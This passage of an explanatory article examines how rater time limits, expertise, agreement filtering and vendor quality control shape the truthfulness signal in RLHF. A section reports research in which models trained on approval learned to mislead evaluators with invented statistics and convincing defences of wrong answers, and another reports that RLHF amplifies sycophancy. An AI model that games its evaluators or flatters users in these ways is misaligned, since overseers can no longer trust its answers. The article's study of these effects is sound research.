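Better data made a larger difference. NVIDIA's reward model built on Llama 3 scored 66.1% on the same benchmark when trained on HelpSteer and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 had more raters per answer, but its prompts were also different and its answers came from stronger models, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra raters alone.

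It is less clear whether correctness scores made chatbots more truthful. NVIDIA trained a chatbot on the first dataset with a method called SteerLM, which labels the training answers with their scores and then prompts the chatbot for high-scoring answers. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, this model assigned an average of 56.1% of the probability to the true options, compared with 49.3% for a model trained on the same conversations without the labels.

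Wang and colleagues then left out one kind of score at a time. Without correctness, the TruthfulQA result fell to 54.7%, which they took as evidence that the correctness scores worked. But it fell further without coherence, complexity or verbosity, reaching 52.2% without verbosity, and rose to 57.5% without helpfulness. The correctness scores may have helped, but oddly, the verbosity scores apparently helped more. Removing correctness caused the largest drop on MT Bench, from 7.54 to 6.92 out of 10, but GPT-4 was the judge there, and its reference answers included the 13 that later turned out to be wrong.

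TruthfulQA results for models trained on HelpSteer2 depended on the training method. The starting model scored 60.3%. Direct preference optimisation raised this to 63.2%, although NVIDIA had chosen the better answer in each pair by helpfulness alone. Reinforcement learning with the combined score, which gave correctness the largest weight, lowered it to 56.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the second model got worse at multiple-choice questions because HelpSteer2 contains few of them. If so, the drop is weak evidence about the accuracy of its written answers.

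### Specialists and a return to comparisons

NVIDIA raised its requirements for raters with HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of 40,476 comparisons (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science and maths answers, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge answers in languages other than English. NVIDIA encouraged raters to search the internet, for example to check facts, and barred them from using language models.

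These rules address two weaknesses of the earlier datasets, but this dataset has no separate score for correctness. Raters said which answer was better and by how much, and justified the choice in one or two sentences. A developer can read the justifications to see whether accuracy decided a comparison, but can't weight accuracy separately as easily as with the earlier datasets.

Scale AI supplied the raters for English, and the vendor Translated supplied those for other languages. Scale AI's raters chose "better" more often than Translated's, who more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its workers to give stronger judgements, or that the prompts in other languages may have been easier. A filter like Llama 3's would keep a larger share of Scale AI's comparisons.

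### When raters agree on a false answer

Agreement on HelpSteer3-Preference was very high after filtering, with a kappa of 0.894 for science and maths and 0.896 for general subjects. The specialists therefore agreed with one another no more than the generalists did. They may have had harder questions and may well have been right more often, but kappa can't show either because it measures only agreement between raters.

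Adding raters also doesn't always make the result more accurate. If three people independently judge whether a claim is true, and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. If the claim is a common misconception and each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

Discarding disagreement can make this worse. Suppose HelpSteer2 had included the answer that recommends dabigatran to a patient with a mechanical heart valve. Two raters with no medical training give it 4 for both helpfulness and correctness, and a pharmacist gives it 0 for both. Because of the gap, two more raters score the answer, and they also give it 4. NVIDIA keeps the three ratings that agree most closely, so the pharmacist's is dropped and the answer enters the dataset with a perfect score and perfect agreement.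 If this happened often, Scale AI might remove the pharmacist for disagreeing with the other raters.

In most cases the outlier is probably the careless rater, and the filtering improves the data. But neither paper that uses correctness scores reports how often those scores matched the facts. To find out, NVIDIA would have had to check a sample against independently verified answers, as it did with GPT-4's 30 reference answers.

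## What time limits, expertise and vendor quality control do to the training signal

Raters can agree on a false answer, so agreement is weak evidence of how often they notice errors. Their detection rate depends on how much time they have, what they know and what the vendor rewards. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much that rate matters for training, and several experiments since 2023 have measured parts of this effect with real raters.

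### A model of one comparison

Suppose raters compare two answers about the Eiffel Tower. Answer A gives the correct year, 1889. Answer B reads better but gives 1899, and each rater notices the mistake with probability d. Raters who notice it choose A 90% of the time, and otherwise forgive the mistake. Raters who miss it choose A only 40% of the time, because B is more pleasant to read. The share of raters who choose A is then:

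P = 0.9d + 0.4(1 − d) = 0.4 + 0.5d

A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score A above B by ln(P/(1 − P)), the reward gap. If the gap is negative, the false answer scores higher. The table gives the gap for several values of d and for a second case in which raters who miss the mistake choose A half the time.

| Who rates | Gap if 40% choose A after missing the error | Gap if 50% do |
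|---|---|---|
| Raters with d = 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| Raters with d = 0.2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Raters with d = 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Experts with d = 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| 30% experts (d = 0.8), 70% others (d = 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.51 |

In the 40% case, training favours the false answer when d is below 0.2, even though nearly all raters who notice the mistake reject the answer. Adding non-experts to a group of experts cuts the gap from 1.39 to 0.22. If experts gave less than a seventh of the ratings, the gap would be negative.

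In the 50% case, raters who miss the error choose at random. Their noise weakens the signal from 1.52 to 0.51 but can't reverse it, however many such raters there are. Whether Gemini's raters should skip subjects they don't know therefore depends heavily on which case is closer to reality. Collecting more ratings doesn't settle this, because a larger sample only gives a more precise measurement of the same gap.

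Guidelines can change every number in the model. An instruction to search raises d. A rule that treats some errors as minor, like the one for Bard, lowers the 90% figure. If only 60% of the raters who noticed the wrong year chose A, the break-even point would rise from d = 0.2 to 0.5.

Small gaps can also have large effects. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised form of training, with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, to explain why chatbots learn to flatter users. Such training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap/β), where β controls how strongly the developer holds the chatbot to its starting point. If the chatbot starts by giving each answer half the time, then with β = 1 and a gap of −0.20 it ends up giving the true answer 45% of the time, the same as the share of raters who chose it. With β = 0.1, it gives the true answer only 12% of the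 time. If experts then supply 30% of the ratings and the gap rises to 0.22, that 12% becomes 90%.

Real training is much less exact, and a chatbot has more than two possible answers. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether training makes a chatbot more or less flattering depends on whether flattering answers tend to earn higher rewards across all the answers it would have written before training. A consistent bias among raters can determine which way the chatbot shifts, but one badly judged pair does not.

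### Which way raters lean when they miss an error

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone affects judgements of truth. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer in a particular way, such as cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers then marked factual and other errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

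The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

In a separate experiment by Hosking and colleagues, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 answers and another rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. A factual error lowered the quality rating much less than a refusal to answer did. This supports the 40% case, although the researchers served as their own experts and the models are now old.

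Raters are also slightly less likely to choose answers that express doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four datasets behind an openly available reward model. Raters chose answers with phrases like "I think" 9% less often than plain statements. They also slightly preferred plain statements to answers with emphatic phrases like "I'm certain".

Raters may also have rejected some hedged answers because the answers were wrong. When the same researchers tested chatbots on multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, and emphatic answers were right 53% of the time.

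That explanation doesn't account for the reward model's scores. The test paired questions about capital cities with only the opening words of a reply, before any city was named. The model scored plain openings at 4.03 on average, emphatic ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86. Nothing in those openings could be true or false, so the model had learned to penalise emphatic and hedged wording itself.

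Newer reward models still have the problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared wrong answers stated directly with wrong answers that admitted uncertainty, and every reward model tested significantly preferred the direct ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A correction to the reward models reduced the bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced other stylistic preferences to the training data of widely used reward models and found that ordinary training magnifies them.

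Non-experts don't always favour the worse answer, though. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' replies to medical questions. The laypeople rated every chatbot favourably and hardly distinguished between them, which is close to the coin toss in the 50% case. They found ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians found them more accurate, but trusted Gemini's replies more when physicians found them more accurate. With so few raters these patterns are tentative, but they suggest that whether non-experts favour better or worse answers can differ between chatbots.

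Generous rating alone distorts comparisons less than scores. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. If raters overrate the accuracy of two answers equally, their choice between the answers doesn't change, but a chatbot would look better than it is in a test that reports average scores.

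### How many errors raters catch

*Human-AI Complementarity* has the most relevant figures for Google because it used sentences from Google's own chatbot in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers recruited 475 people without special fact-checking skills, gave them a tutorial and a short quiz, and had them research 1,918 sentences online. Their verdicts matched those of trained fact-checkers 75.1% of the time. This shows that ordinary raters make many mistakes even when their only job is to check facts, but the figure isn't an estimate of d because it counts true sentences as well as false ones.

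They rated about 25 sentences an hour, or one every two and a half minutes. Some of Bard's raters had three minutes for a whole answer. In a later round, raters worked at about half the earlier pace, and those without AI help reached 82.7%. The extra time may not explain that result, because many of them had practised in earlier rounds, and the pace figure includes raters who also had an AI's research to read.

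Paying raters for accuracy helped little. In one test, they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. On the sentences an AI fact-checker was least sure about, raters' accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus seemed to help on the sentences the AI got wrong, where raters' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Lack of effort evidently wasn't the main reason for the raters' mistakes.

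Specialists also misjudge many claims when the material is hard. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked PhD-level researchers to check long AI-written reports on questions the researchers had proposed in their own fields. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests with known answers, and about four in five of those contained a planted error. The specialists got only 60.8% of the tests right, even though they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

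If a right answer means correctly judging whether a claim is sound, the specialists must have caught between about 51% and 76% of the planted errors. The lower figure assumes that they accepted every sound claim, and the higher one that they accepted none. The model's value of d = 0.8 for experts may therefore be too high for difficult subjects. With d = 0.5, the gap from experts alone would be 0.62 rather than 1.39.

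Huang and colleagues then had AI systems challenge the specialists' verdicts and supply evidence, and the specialists decided who was right. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden tests was 90.9%. The gain presumably came partly from rechecking the same claims and partly from the AI's research. The result suggests that specialists are more accurate when developers ask them to settle a dispute using the evidence presented than when they ask for a single verdict.

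The effect of who does the rating is easier to see in ordinary preference comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. In 2,885 cases, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those cases. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other half the time.

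The raters were judging quality in general, so these figures don't show which group was right about facts. Some of the disagreement among experts may not concern facts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts disagreed about the safety of chatbots' answers because they followed different clinical philosophies. An average of their scores would represent a view none of them held.

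Jha also found that the experts' and crowdworkers' ratings put the six chatbots in the dataset in the same order, since most of the differences cancelled out. The chatbots happened to be fairly far apart, which limits how much this result can reassure a developer that uses ratings only for measurement. Jha estimated that with ten chatbots spread over the same range, changing the raters would have an 86% chance of changing the order. A reward model learns from the individual choices, so it could also pick up differences that cancel out in the averages, but Jha did not test this.

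### When training makes errors harder to spot

The model treats d as fixed, but training may lower it. If raters catch clumsy errors and miss subtle ones, a chatbot trained on their choices will make fewer clumsy errors, and its remaining errors will be the kind raters miss.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models against reward signals meant to resemble human judgement. People evaluated answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program and could run their own tests. Each experiment used 250 questions, and evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

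The table shows how often evaluators approved an answer that was actually wrong.

| Task and reward signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model built from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models gave hardly any more correct answers than before, but they defended wrong ones better, for example with invented statistics or arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. If the evaluators' approvals are a rough guide to d, then d fell from 0.59 to 0.35 in the first row. In the model, that would shrink the reward gap in favour of the truth from 0.82 to 0.30.

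Wen and colleagues gave every evaluator of the same task the same time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much the deadline contributed. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after training, so more time might have helped.

A more serious objection is that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found when they examined it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward an answer for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

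Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with full stories and a newer model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, the model learned little. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval can create a reason to mislead people, but argue that the original experiment probably exaggerated how strong this effect is in practice.

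The criticism is convincing, and it changes what the experiment can show. The evaluators did approve more wrong answers, but they were judging models that had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Wen and colleagues had found something similar. When they rewarded correctness directly, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

Both papers therefore suggest that a reward signal needs to contain information about truth. Raters who don't open a source are in much the same position as the reward model that wasn't given the story.

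### Help from AI, with and without permission

Giving raters an AI assistant is one way to raise d without giving them more time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, an AI fact-checker with a search tool matched the trained fact-checkers on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for lay raters. On the 280 sentences where its own confidence estimate was lowest, its accuracy was only 60.5%, and people working alone did better.

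On those 280 sentences, showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were not significantly more accurate than raters working alone, because they followed the AI when it was wrong. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI judged the sentences on which its confidence was high and several people judged the rest with the quotations.

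Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped. The full display, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, so lay raters would probably beat the best fact-checking system on fewer sentences today.

Raters have also used AI without telling anyone. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise texts. They estimated from keystrokes and the wording of the summaries that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated around 30% in a similar task. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to copy and paste roughly halved its use,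 but workers who were asked not to use one wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords.

Writing a summary is much easier to hand to a chatbot than researching a date, so those percentages may not apply to truthfulness ratings. Secret chatbot use also wouldn't always make the ratings worse, since a rater who consulted a good fact-checking system might well do better than one who searched alone.

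Raters who consult the same chatbot may make the same mistakes. Suppose three raters ask a chatbot whether a patient with a mechanical heart valve can switch to dabigatran, and it wrongly answers yes. All three then pass an answer that recommends the dangerous switch. The vendor sees three matching judgements that appear independent but come from one source. If that source was the developer's own chatbot, training would reinforce an error the chatbot already makes.

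### Tests, agreement scores and speed targets

Vendors can't observe how carefully someone checks a fact, so they rely on indirect signs. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists the usual ones, including "gold" questions, which look like ordinary tasks but have a known answer, and agreement between raters. Raters who do badly may receive more training, or the vendor may discard their work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes checks by experts as the industry's main method of quality control for preference data.

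A gold question scores raters against the answer its author expects. A rater who looks up the Eiffel Tower's opening year will pass if the author did too, but will fail if the author preferred the lively answer and missed its wrong year. GlobalLogic's Gemini raters had to reach 97% accuracy, so a few faulty questions could have put a careful rater below the threshold.

Choosing gold questions automatically carries a similar risk. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) selects the comparisons on which a reward model has the highest confidence about which answer is better. This avoids questions on which reasonable people differ, but the model's confidence can also be high because nearly all earlier raters missed the same error. The false answer then becomes the official one. The researchers suggest that experts review the selected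 questions, which would help if those experts looked up the claims in the answers.

There is also good evidence that such tests identify better raters. Among the 90 people Liu and colleagues tested, those who answered every gold question correctly were more accurate on the ordinary tasks than those who got any wrong. The difference was larger than with obvious tests such as "Please select the first option", which any attentive person can pass without judging the answers. The ordinary tasks were preference comparisons, so accuracy on them didn't necessarily mean telling true from false.

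Raters can pay attention and still miss factual errors. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, some pairs included an answer to a different prompt, and crowdworkers correctly rated it lower more than 97% of the time. They were clearly reading the answers, yet raters recruited in much the same way missed factual errors. To measure d, a vendor would first have to verify the correct answers, then plant believable factual errors like those in DeepFact.

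Bonuses for passing have another limit. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that as a vendor adds test questions, a worker who wants the bonus can better predict whether they will pass, so their effort settles close to the minimum that earns it. The vendor therefore has to set the pass mark at the quality it wants.

Scoring raters on agreement can reinforce either the true answer or the false one. Suppose a vendor compares each rater's choice with the majority of three others. In the model's 40% case with d = 0.1, that majority chooses the false answer 57% of the time, so a rater who looks up the year is more likely to lose marks than one who doesn't. With d = 0.6, the majority chooses the true answer 78% of the time, so a rater who looks up the year is less likely to lose marks.

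Filtering by agreement works in the same way. If a developer keeps only comparisons on which three independent raters agree, the reward gap triples. A gap of 0.85 in favour of the truth grows to 2.54, but a gap of −0.20, favouring the error, becomes −0.60. The high agreement in the HelpSteer datasets is therefore reassuring only if most raters caught most of the errors.

Combining several judgements usually makes fact-checking more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised lay raters' accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% according to the main text, or to 84.7% according to the appendix. Those raters had researched the sentences, and most of them judged correctly.

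Speed targets more consistently discourage searching. Suppose one task in 20 is a gold question, and one gold question in ten contains an error that only a search would reveal. A rater who never searches then risks a bad mark on one task in 200, while a rater who always searches loses time on every task. With a three-minute limit and the threat of a locked account, it makes sense for the rater to search less. The vendor could change that by including more such errors in its gold questions or by not counting search time.

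Reviewers can also check raters' written explanations. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), raters had to explain 28% of their choices in the project's main phase. The researchers and their vendor removed more than 350 raters who failed several checks, and treated pasted text and suspected AI writing as grounds for removal.

### The missing experiment

No public study isolates the effect of a named company's rater guidelines on the truthfulness of its model. The experiments described here measured raters, reward models or models trained for research. Liu and colleagues point out that developers mix data from many human and AI sources, so even the developer can't easily trace a change in the finished chatbot to one group of raters.

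Two studies of Llama 2 provide some indirect evidence that Meta's raters favoured confident answers. Hosking and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter chat version sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality ratings. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that Llama 2 models expressed doubt more often than certainty before Meta's fine-tuning, and that the pattern reversed afterwards. But neither study examined Meta's comparisons or its guidelines, and the fine-tuning changed much else.

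With its resources, Google could test its skip rule directly and fairly easily. It could give the same specialist prompts to two similar groups of raters, with only one group allowed to skip, and train an otherwise identical reward model on each group's choices. It could then count how often each model scored the true answer higher on questions that specialists had already checked. If the no-skip group's model was merely less decisive, the extra ratings had mostly added noise. If it scored the false answers higher, the raters had tended to favor false answers.
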